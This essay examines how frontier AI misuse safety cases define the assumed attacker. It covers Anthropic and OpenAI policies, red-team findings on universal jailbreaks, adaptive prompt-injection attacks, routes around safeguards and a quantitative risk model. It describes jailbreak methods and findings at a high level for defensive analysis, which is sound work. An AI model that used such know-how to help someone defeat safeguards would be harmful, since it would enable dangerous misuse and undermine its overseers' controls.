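# Should AI safety cases assume that attackers use the same frontier model being defended?

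## Safety cases, safeguards and the assumed attacker

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to them over the internet, and the strongest can give real help to someone who wants to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. The companies therefore put safeguards around each model to keep users from getting dangerous help from it. Before releasing a model, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. How good they need to be depends on an attacker's skill, money and patience, and now also on the AI models the attacker can use to look for weak points. Those may include the model under attack.

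### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries already use them. Engineers there once showed that a system was safe by following design rules, but after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine a system as a whole. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recount this history and propose using safety cases for AI.

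They divide a safety case into four components. The objective is what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. In their sketch, the system must have a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is a tree of claims that together imply the objective. Evidence, such as test results and expert reports, supports the claims at the bottom of the tree. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, including who can access the model and which safeguards are running. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. A safety case usually informs a "go or no go" decision, such as whether to release a model.

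Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that some engineers think they create false assurance, though most practitioners consider them effective. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that work on alignment safety cases has borrowed the name but departs from established practice, and rarely follows a system's hazards through its whole life. That gap is serious for misuse, because attackers get better tools after a model's release while the safety case for releasing it stays the same unless someone revises it.

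### From "it cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

A developer can argue in two ways that a model will not help with a harm such as a major cyberattack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes an inability argument as the claim that the system is not capable of the harm "even absent any safeguards". The other argument claims that the system is not capable of it "given existing safeguards". To support an inability argument, testers give the model hard tasks and show that it fails them. To support an argument from safeguards, testers have to try to break the safeguards, and the result depends on who they are, how long they try and what help they have.

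Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers relied largely on their models' inability to cause serious harm. That argument no longer holds for the leading models, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rated the GPT-5.6 family "High" for both cyber and biological risk under OpenAI's risk policy. Two months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the next model, Astra, "Critical", the top level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

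Anthropic is in a similar position. It judges that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Uplift is how much a tool raises someone's chance of success, or cuts the time needed, compared with the other tools available. The public gets Claude Fable 5, which SecurityWeek describes as a Mythos-class model with safeguards. When a request touches on sensitive cyber or biological matters, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. That result holds only as long as the safeguards recognise the request, even though it looks like an inability claim.

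### Layers of safeguards, and the words for attacks on them

Developers stack several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, detect and block dangerous uses. Some of OpenAI's classifiers read the conversation, while others monitor patterns inside the model as it writes and can pause the answer while a second system checks it. OpenAI also reviews users whose activity crosses a risk threshold and may restrict or ban them. Vetted professionals can apply for looser limits. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) adds identity checks, cash rewards for reported weaknesses and daily patching. Developers also use ordinary computer security to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the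 model.

Anthropic describes a jailbreak as an unusual way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker needs to find only one. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to turn the agent against its user. A red team is a group of people or AI systems that a developer engages to attack its safeguards before real attackers do. Red teams may have white-box access, which includes the model's internal numerical values, or black-box access, which lets them only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer would. Grey-box access lies between the two.

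Testers mainly report their results as an attack success rate or an evasion cost. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test items, on which the attack gets past the defence. The evasion cost is the time an attacker must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of harmful requests answered. Evasion cost is more informative about risk, but it depends on who the attacker is. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gives a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. That figure is based on the effort of the institute's experts, so it doesn't show how long a beginner, or an expert helped by a strong AI model, would need.

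### One safeguard, two attackers

In a safety case, the assumed attacker is the person or group, with stated skill, money, time and tools, that the developer claims its safeguards will withstand. Even an inability argument needs an assumed attacker. Goemans and colleagues build each of their risk models from a threat actor, a route to harm and a target, for example a technical non-expert whom the model helps to find flaws in critical infrastructure. In an argument from safeguards, the developer must estimate both what the attacker could do with the model's help and how long the attacker would need to extract that help.

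Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, show how much a safety case's conclusion can depend on the attacker it assumes. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' flagship models in July 2026 for the research organisation FAR.AI. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts, drawing mostly on public methods, across chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, explosive and cyber threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one domain. Random search produced 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. Neither random search nor the experts produced any against GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer whose safety case assumes a novice with borrowed methods and a small budget could fairly cite that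 result as a pass.

UK AISI's skilled team got a very different result. OpenAI reports that the team found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing, often within hours, and that some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks to find and exploit software flaws.

This comparison is imperfect. Timm and colleagues are specialists standing in for low-effort attackers, and they left out methods that adapt to the target's responses. The UK AISI team had grey-box access that no outside attacker has. It could read the conversation monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. OpenAI had also worked to fix the reported jailbreaks by launch, so the system that FAR.AI tested a few days later was probably somewhat harder to break, though UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

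Skill, persistence and inside knowledge account for the gap between the two results. An AI model can plausibly supply some of the skill and persistence. If it supplies enough, a novice with a good model starts to perform like the skilled team, and the developer can no longer learn much about novices by testing against unaided ones.

### What security engineers concede to the enemy

Arguments about what an attacker should be assumed to have are much older than AI. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second holds that a cipher should not require secrecy and should do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, has to stay hidden. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later phrased the principle as "the enemy knows the system". The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reported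 that, according to a former official at the US National Security Agency's computer security centre, people there assumed that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason to assume that attackers know how AI safeguards work, but a weaker reason to assume that they have the model. OpenAI partly adopted the first assumption when it opened its monitoring to UK AISI. The principle covers what the enemy knows, while modern cryptographers address how much work the enemy can do by stating how much computation a cipher should withstand. Also, a cipher's users can quickly change a leaked key, but refusal training and classifiers have no key, so after a leak the developer has to retrain or patch them. Bellovin's anecdote is closer to the AI case because the enemy has the device and can take as long as it likes to examine it.

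Machine-learning researchers learned a related lesson from watching defences fail. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test instead of being taken from a fixed list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences against prompt injection, both of which change how trusted and untrusted text appear in the model's input. When the attacks were a standard benchmark's fixed set, success rates were as low as 1%. With an automated search that adapted to each defence, the rate rose above 95% for both. Human red-teamers also got through, with 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other. Real attackers adapt too, so the low rate, though accurate for the fixed attacks, does not measure the threat they pose.

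A test therefore has to state what the attacker knows and how often the attacker may try. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, includes a non-adaptive attacker that does not know the defence and uses fixed material, and an adaptive attacker that gets up to ten rounds of black-box queries with feedback. In a further setting, the attacker reuses material prepared against a different agent and never queries the target before the attack. None of these settings specifies how capable the attacker's own AI is, though a capable model can provide the labour that adapting an attack takes.

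### Five meanings of "the same model"

The phrase "uses the same frontier model" can mean several things, which differ widely in what the attacker can do and how many people could be that attacker.

| Grade of attacker model | Who could plausibly have it | What holds the attacker back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The released model with its safeguards on | Anyone who can open an account | Refusals, classifiers and bans, which also apply to requests for help with an attack |
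| 2. The same model without safeguards | Some of the developer's staff; government testers by agreement; whoever steals the weights; in effect, anyone with a good universal jailbreak | Getting hold of it |
| 3. The best open-weight model | Anyone who can buy or rent the hardware | Lower capability than the frontier; the developer cannot watch or ban anyone |
| 4. Resold or stolen access | Anyone who can pay a reseller or take over an account | The same refusals and classifiers as the original account holder meets; bans matter less |
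| 5. A model trained specifically to attack | Frontier developers, well-funded red teams and probably states; in weaker form, groups able to retrain an open-weight model | The cost and expertise of training |

Safeguards can greatly change how useful a model is to an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completes 2.4% of tasks that ask for a working demonstration of a software exploit in its ordinary configuration, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the looser setting for vetted defenders. Daybreak Blue still blocks a good deal, so it falls between the first two grades. A stolen account with Daybreak Blue access is much more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, and OpenAI requires individual members to switch on extra account security before they can use the setting.

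The model without safeguards is usually a helpful-only model, a version that never had refusal training or has had its protections removed. Few outsiders have legitimate access to one, though OpenAI has given UK AISI such variants for testing. A jailbreak can put an attacker in nearly the same position, since those that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. But an attacker who already has an unguarded model can ask it for dangerous help directly, and has little reason to attack the safeguards on the public version, except perhaps to sell a jailbreak or prepare for the next release. This grade therefore makes most sense as a deliberately harsh test condition.

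Most outsiders could get unrestricted help from open-weight models, whose parameters are public. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) put 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to a range of models for the company Scale AI. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time, against less than 16% for every closed frontier model and less than 1% for the best two. The 44% figure may understate the danger, because anyone running an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. The danger then depends mainly on how far the model's capabilities trail the frontier. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

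OpenAI already uses a purpose-built attacker model, GPT-Red, to find jailbreaks and prompt injections in its own models and to train later models to resist them. An outsider would have to build an equivalent, probably starting from an open-weight model.

A matched attacker is an assumed attacker who can use a model as capable as the one being defended. The term covers both a customer with an ordinary account and a thief with the weights, so it doesn't specify whether the attacker faces safeguards. The customer faces them on every request. A user of an open-weight model avoids them but has a somewhat less capable model. Only an unguarded frontier model, or a frontier model trained to attack, provides frontier capability without safeguards, and very few people outside the developers could get either without first breaking safeguards or stealing weights.

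## What published safety cases and company frameworks assume about attackers

In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues, some of them staff of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could meaningfully help a novice with a large-scale attack. The safety case defines a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and it counts an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The definition specifies the novice's experience in the dangerous field, such as biology, but not their skill at bypassing a model's safeguards or the software they have for doing so.

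The argument relies heavily on the attacker being a novice. Its top claim is that the model doesn't raise risk above a set threshold. Three claims support this: first, that the model can add to the risk only by helping novices along one particular route; second, that the risk from that route stays below the threshold while the developer runs the safeguards and follows its procedures; and third, that the safeguards will stay in place. The first claim excludes experts, criminal groups and states, based on expert judgement about capability tests. Clymer and colleagues support the third with their judgement that nobody outside the developer seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That one judgement has to cover the possibility that someone steals the weights and runs them without safeguards. Both judgements would be harder to defend for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic thinks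 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Most of the detail supports the claim that risk stays below the threshold. The developer must show that its safeguard test errs on the side of caution. Among other things, its red-teamers must be "more competent on average than individual novice misuse actors, competitively resourced, and well-incentivized". The hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them large sums for success and drops those who do much worse than their peers. It excludes its own shareholders, who might prefer the model to pass. It also opens the task to the public through a bounty programme that pays only for results.

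### What "other AI models" lets the red team do

Clymer and colleagues let the red team use anything that novices could get once the model is public. Their list includes the internet, research papers, social media, black markets, crowd-work sites, a cash budget and "other AI models". They don't specify which models the red team can use, or how much.

The list covers whatever novices can get, so it grows without anyone rewriting it. On a plain reading, a red team working to these rules today should have the public frontier models with their safeguards on and the leading open-weight models with their safeguards removed. It would not get a copy of the model under test without safeguards, because no novice would have one. The $30,000 budget would also pay for many attacks, since the automated search by Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks in two flagship models for less than $300 each.

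The wording permits AI help but doesn't require it, so a red-teamer who works by hand out of habit would satisfy it. Paying for success presumably pushes people towards whatever works, but a developer who relies on such a test should still state which models its red-teamers used and what they spent on them. Otherwise, a reviewer can't judge whether the team was as well resourced as a novice with a good model.

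AI help also affects the claim about competence. A contractor with years of practice is far better at jailbreaking than an unaided novice, which gives the test a margin of safety. If a model does most of the jailbreaking for both of them, that margin shrinks. The test may still give a fair estimate of what a novice can do, but the developer can no longer assume that the estimate is too high.

Several other rules have the opposite effect. Red-teamers may fulfil the harmful requests in any order, starting with the easiest, whereas someone with a real project needs particular answers at particular times. They learn how good each submitted answer was and may try again. In the main test, they keep their accounts after suspicious behaviour but receive a time penalty to represent the ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round identity checks, and experts then adjust the figure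 for illegal methods that the team can't use. This adjustment matters for attackers with stolen accounts and is based entirely on judgement.

The claim about competence also compares one red-teamer with one novice, while many people search at once and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues address this by continuing the test after release. Red-teamers may look for jailbreaks online and buy them on black markets, and the developer has a month to correct a deployment that is heading over the threshold. They accept that this approach is hard to justify where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, or where harm comes too fast for a patch. Cyberattacks by AI agents probably fall into the second group, since an agent can do a great deal in a month.

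### Anthropic's attackers grow with the model

Developers of real models have to specify which actual attackers they are defending against. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), the assumed attacker depends on what the model can do.

The lowest threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and the attackers are individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A developer should argue strongly that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Safeguards should be hard to bypass "reliably, sustainably", so an occasional jailbreak does not by itself defeat the argument.

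For novel weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, the assumed attacker is a well-resourced team, such as Anthropic's example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. Even a team like that should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. At the threshold for models that could automate the work of top research teams, the attackers include both the developer's own insiders, up to the chief executive, and users backed by the most capable states.

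These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. It expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons continuously but doesn't guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting.

Anthropic does not say in the policy whether any of these attackers use AI to break the safeguards. This omission matters least for the well-funded team, which would presumably buy whatever works. It matters more for the attacker with a basic background, because a developer could meet the standard for unaided undergraduates and still be vulnerable to the same undergraduates using a good AI agent.

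The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, though this is the field where AI models can already do much of an attacker's work. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, the commentator thezvi calls it odd to leave cyber out of the core threat models. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks that in practice a developer has to deal with them.

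Anthropic's plan for its automated research threshold doesn't describe the attacker. Instead, Anthropic wants its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. Those participants adopt new AI tools as they appear, so the standard should rise without anyone revising it. But they work within the law and the programmes' rules, and the best-equipped attackers have no reason to join.

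### Seven routes to an unguarded answer

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025), published when the company first used its stronger tier of safeguards, explains its reasoning about novices more fully. The report covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It assumes attackers have a basic science background and need dozens of answers over weeks or months. One lucky answer would therefore do them little good, so the company concentrates on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities mostly intact. It provisionally leaves shorter exchanges out of its main analysis, but acknowledges that a novice might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help.

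Anthropic then considers seven routes:

1. The attacker uses a universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search.
2. The attacker discovers one alone and keeps it private.
3. The attacker gets a private one from somebody else, for instance on a black market.
4. The attacker becomes a trusted customer with looser limits, or steals such a customer's access.
5. The attacker steals the model's weights.
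6. Somebody else steals the weights and makes an unguarded version widely available.
7. The attacker asks only innocent-looking questions and still gets significant help.

Anthropic considered a public jailbreak by far the most likely route. It expected one to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and to make the model somewhat less capable. Anthropic appears to have kept this ranking in its February 2026 Risk Report, which has a separate section on publicly known universal jailbreaks and groups the remaining routes under "Other threat variants".

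None of the seven routes includes an attacker who uses AI to find the jailbreak. Most of the evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find comes from tests with human attackers. In a public challenge against an earlier set of classifiers, 339 participants got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four of them did so on all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 hours each. In an earlier exercise, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's. Anthropic does not report what AI tools any of them used. It warns that red-teamers would learn and that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than the ones in these tests.

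The 50-hour average also informs the company's bounty, which pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. At the top rate, a skilled person would earn $520 an hour. The novice imagined by Clymer and colleagues could narrowly outbid the company by spending nearly all of the $30,000. If AI tools cut the 50 hours to a few, the bounty would become more attractive, but so would selling to criminals, and fewer sellers would need to be skilled.

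Anthropic thinks someone working alone is unlikely to find a jailbreak well before the bounty hunters and the people who post jailbreaks online. Without that lead, the jailbreak gives no lasting help, because Anthropic can fix a weakness once it learns of it. If everyone gets the same AI tools, the bounty hunters speed up too, and this argument about private jailbreaks may still hold. It is weaker against an attacker with a better tool than theirs. It would also weaken if automated search made jailbreaks so easy to find that many separate attackers each had a different one, since fixing those that came to light would leave the rest in use.

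Anthropic uses AI to make those repairs. Language models write variations on a reported jailbreak, and the company retrains its classifiers on them. In a test on about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, retraining this way on the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The speed is encouraging, but the people who wrote the later prompts had not been attacking the retrained classifier, so the test doesn't show how it would fare against someone adapting to it. An attacker could also use a language model to produce variations, which the company doesn't discuss in its account of the routes.

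Anthropic promised to revisit the whole argument at least once a year, and sooner if the threat changed. It gave as examples changes in how long an attacker needs access, how many potential attackers there are and how complex the route to harm is. It did not list better AI tools for breaking safeguards, though these could easily change how many people are able to mount an attack.

A developer can assume a very capable attacker and still miss a gap that takes no skill to exploit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that its blocking classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with the models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed those safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models through these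 platforms. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the weakest attackers in Anthropic's threat model. The closest route to this is the one about trusted customers, but contractors are not customers.

### Old tools in the baseline, new tools in the attack

Anthropic's documents do mention other AI models, but as part of the baseline for measuring uplift. To set that baseline, a developer has to decide what an attacker could use instead of its model. Anthropic's safeguards report uses a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023. For novel weapons, Anthropic's policy gives the similar example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

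Developers have a good reason to fix the baseline date. If they compared each new model with the models already on sale, each could look like a small step, and the total danger could become very large without anyone crossing a threshold. But the baseline covers only what an attacker could achieve without the new model, not the tools the attacker uses to break into it. A developer can consistently measure uplift against the tools of 2023 and test its safeguards against the tools of 2026, and it probably should. Using the 2023 baseline for both would mean testing safeguards against tools that are three years out of date.

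The table compares the attackers in the documents discussed so far.

| Source and setting | Assumed attacker | Money, time and access | AI help in breaking safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, example safety case | Novice with little or no experience in the field | Under $30,000; more than two weeks per attempt | Yes: the red team may use "other AI models" |
| Anthropic, policy on known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals and small groups with basic technical backgrounds | No figures | No mention |
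| Anthropic, policy on novel chemical and biological weapons | Well-resourced team | For example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | No mention |
| Anthropic, policy on automated research | Any users, including state-backed ones, and insiders | State resources; for insiders, the highest level of access | No mention |
| Anthropic, 2025 safeguards report | People with basic science backgrounds | Weeks to months; dozens of questions | No mention in the seven routes |

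### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and government guidance

OpenAI's risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, starts from a similar attacker. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" for biological risk if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, an even older baseline than Anthropic's. For cyberattacks, it defines the level by what the model can automate, such as a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target, and names no particular attacker. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to actors with low to medium resources in its first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

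Governments have largely left the choice of attacker to developers. The UK institute's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation*, from February 2025, set out five steps, which Clymer and colleagues follow. The developer states the threat actor and scenario, describes its safeguards, gathers evidence, plans for testing after release and argues that the evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues also take many of their rules for red teams from the institute's advice on gathering evidence. In the United States, the standards agency NIST likewise asked developers to describe who might misuse a model, in draft guidance on misuse issued in January 2025.

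The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow its safety and security chapter must test a model with as much skill at drawing out its capabilities as misusers would realistically have. This seems to cover AI tools as soon as attackers have them. But each developer judges what is realistic, so two developers could equip their testers very differently.

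In April 2025, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposed another way to handle the problem, which is to give the red team advantages that real attackers lack. These are meant to compensate for the team's small size and limited time, since outside attackers can put in far more effort overall. If the team still fails, the developer has some reason to think that real attackers will fail too.

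UK AISI's grey-box access in its tests of GPT-5.6 was an advantage of this kind. Clymer and colleagues allow a milder one, the free choice of requests. The idea is appealing for the question of matched attackers because a developer need not predict which AI tools outsiders will have next year. The developer could give its red team an unguarded copy of the model under test and treat any success as an upper limit on the danger.

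Nobody has shown how many months of outside attackers' effort are equivalent to seeing the classifiers' verdicts. Inside knowledge may also be the wrong kind of advantage, because it helps testers choose promising attacks, whereas AI agents mainly let attackers try more attacks. If a red team with this access fails, the result is reassuring. If it succeeds, as UK AISI's did, the developer can answer that real attackers wouldn't have had the same access, and it is hard to say how much of the result would remain without it.

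### Scoring a jailbreak when the attacker's tools keep changing

A developer also has to judge the jailbreaks that people find after release. Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been working on with industry partners, when it brought Claude Fable 5 back after a withdrawal. It hopes that companies and governments will use the scale to describe jailbreaks in the same terms. The scale has five levels, from 0 for a finding of no real concern to 4 for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

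Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The highest mark goes to output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. *Ease of weaponization* is how little human effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example when the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0.

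Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, disclosed in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw, and no other tool could have done so, the jailbreak would have been serious. If someone gets a present-day model to find the same flaw, the rating is zero, even though the model does the same thing, because every security scanner already detects it.

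Anthropic draws the line for Fable 5's classifiers in much the same way. They are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. Searches that those models can already do fall into a lower-risk group, and the company would prefer to allow many of them because defenders need them. As competitors improve, then, some requests should move from the blocked group to the lower-risk one, whereas the baseline for biological weapons is fixed at 2023. A moving baseline keeps a developer from blocking help that everyone already has. Unlike a fixed date, though, it lets several companies each cite the others' models as the baseline while all of their models become more dangerous.

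Better AI in attackers' hands therefore lowers the score for capability gain, but it should raise the scores on two other axes, discoverability and ease of weaponization. Anthropic gives a discoverability score of zero to a technique that takes months of specialist work to find. If an AI agent could do that work in a weekend, the technique would be much easier to discover, even though nothing about the defended model had changed. Anthropic measures ease of weaponization by human effort and the user's skill with language models, and an agent could supply much of both. The draft doesn't specify whether the imagined attacker has such an agent, so two careful assessors could give the same jailbreak different levels.

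The worst case for a developer is an attacker whose AI is good at finding jailbreaks but much weaker than the defended model at hacking. The jailbreak then adds a lot of capability, because it unlocks something the attacker's own tools can't do, and it is also easy to find and use. An assessor who imagines a person working by hand would underrate both how easy the jailbreak is to find and how easy it is to use, and these measure how soon it becomes a real problem.

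## How the attacker's strength changes a risk estimate

An attacker who can get past a model's safeguards in nine days is more dangerous than one who needs ninety, and a developer deciding whether to release the model has to estimate how much more dangerous. Clymer and colleagues' example safety case includes a small mathematical model that converts a red team's measurement of the effort needed to evade safeguards into expected damage per year. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a plain-language summary of the paper, presents this link between safeguard tests and overall risk as the key contribution.

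### From evasion cost to expected damage

In the paper's example, novices try to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Experts on the threat estimate four inputs:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year
- *D*, the expected damage if an attempt succeeds
- *f(t)*, the distribution of the time that people put into an attempt before they stop
- *p_none(t)*, the chance that an attempt has succeeded after time *t* if the developer has released no assistant

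Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities supply two more quantities. *p_pre(t)* is the same chance for someone using the assistant without safeguards, and *Q* is the number of harmful requests a novice would make of the assistant per day. The red team supplies *E(r)*, the effort needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. *E(r)* is a random variable because some attackers are luckier or more skilled than others.

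From these the model derives *p_post(t)*, the chance of success with the guarded assistant:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker with an unguarded model needs r/Q days to make *r* requests, and safeguards add E(r) days. An attacker who spends r/Q + E(r) days on the guarded model gets the same answers as the unguarded user, and so has the same chance of success. In this risk model, safeguards delay attackers but never make an answer worse, so they reduce risk only because some people stop before they succeed.

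The expected damage per year, with whichever success curve *p(t)* applies, is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over the different lengths of time that people invest. The uplift from the guarded model is the difference between two such figures:

U = R(post) − R(none)

R(none) should use the no-assistant curve, *p_none*. The *p_pre* printed in the paper must be a mistake, because it conflicts with the paper's definitions and would make it impossible for the calculation to show a guarded model adding any risk.

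As an example with invented numbers, suppose a novice needs 60 answers and makes two requests a day. An unguarded model would supply them in 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days, getting all the answers takes 120 days. If AI help cuts the evasion to 9 days, it takes 39 days. If every attacker gives up after 60 days, AI help raises the share who get all the answers from zero to 100%.

An attacker might succeed without the full set of answers, so the risk model should also include how many answers each attacker has by day 60. Suppose evasion time is spread evenly across the answers. Without AI help, each answer takes half a day of ordinary work and a day and a half of evasion, so the attacker has 30 answers by day 60. An unguarded user would have had them on day 15. With AI help, the attacker has 92 answers by day 60, which an unguarded user would have had on day 46.

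To estimate damage, suppose that an attacker's chance of success with an unguarded model rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, reaching 6% on day 60, compared with 1% on day 60 with no assistant. Suppose also that there are 20 attempts a year and that each success does $1 billion of damage. An unguarded model would then add $1 billion a year to expected damage. If attackers have no AI help in getting past the safeguards, their chance of success is 1.5% and the guarded model adds $100 million a year, so the safeguards remove 90% of the added risk. With AI help, the chance is 4.6% and the guarded model adds about $720 million a year, so the safeguards remove about 28%.

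These results depend heavily on when people give up. If every attacker would work for a year, all of them would get their 60 answers with or without AI help, and the 81 days saved would matter much less. AI help does the most harm when many people would otherwise stop just short of getting their answers. A developer therefore needs a decent estimate of how long attackers will keep trying, but there have been few pathogen attacks to base one on.

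The risk also depends on when the attacker has to do the work of evasion. An attacker looking for a universal jailbreak spends most of the effort before getting the first answer, and little after that until the developer patches the weakness. If all 90 days of evasion come at the start, an attacker who quits on day 60 gets nothing from the model. If AI help cuts the search to 9 days, the same attacker has 51 days left for the project and a 5.1% chance of success. Two sets of safeguards that take the same total time to evade for 60 requests can therefore leave quite different risks, so a red team should report the whole curve of evasion time against number of requests rather than a single number.

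Taken literally, the central relation also implies that someone still searching for a jailbreak on day 60 has no chance of success, compared with 1% for someone with no assistant, so the guarded model would appear to make the world safer. A real attacker would abandon the assistant and continue without it. *p_post* should therefore never fall below *p_none*, and a developer who leaves out that floor could understate the risk.

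*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected real estimates of a similar kind from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These figures correspond roughly to R(none) and R for an unguarded model, except that they cover language models in general. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that the experts' estimate fell back close to 0.3% when they considered measures such as safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. An attacker's AI could weaken the model safeguards by finding jailbreaks, but jailbreaks would not affect DNA screening.

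### Other models also help with the attack itself

The example so far assumes that the attacker uses AI only to break safeguards. A strong model can also help with the rest of the attack, which raises the chance that the attack succeeds without the defended model. Suppose other models raise this chance from 1% to 4% and leave the curve for the unguarded model unchanged.

| What the attacker's other models can do | Chance of success without the defended model | Chance of success with it, safeguards on | Damage per year that the defended model adds | Total expected damage per year |
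|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 1% | 1.5% | $100 million | $300 million |
| Break safeguards | 1% | 4.6% | $720 million | $920 million |
| Break safeguards and help with the attack | 4% | 4.6% | $120 million | $920 million |

When attackers have both kinds of help, the developer can truthfully report that its model adds only slightly more risk than it did when attackers had no AI, even though total expected damage has tripled. The added risk is a good measure of what withdrawing this one model would achieve, but a poor measure of how much danger people are in.

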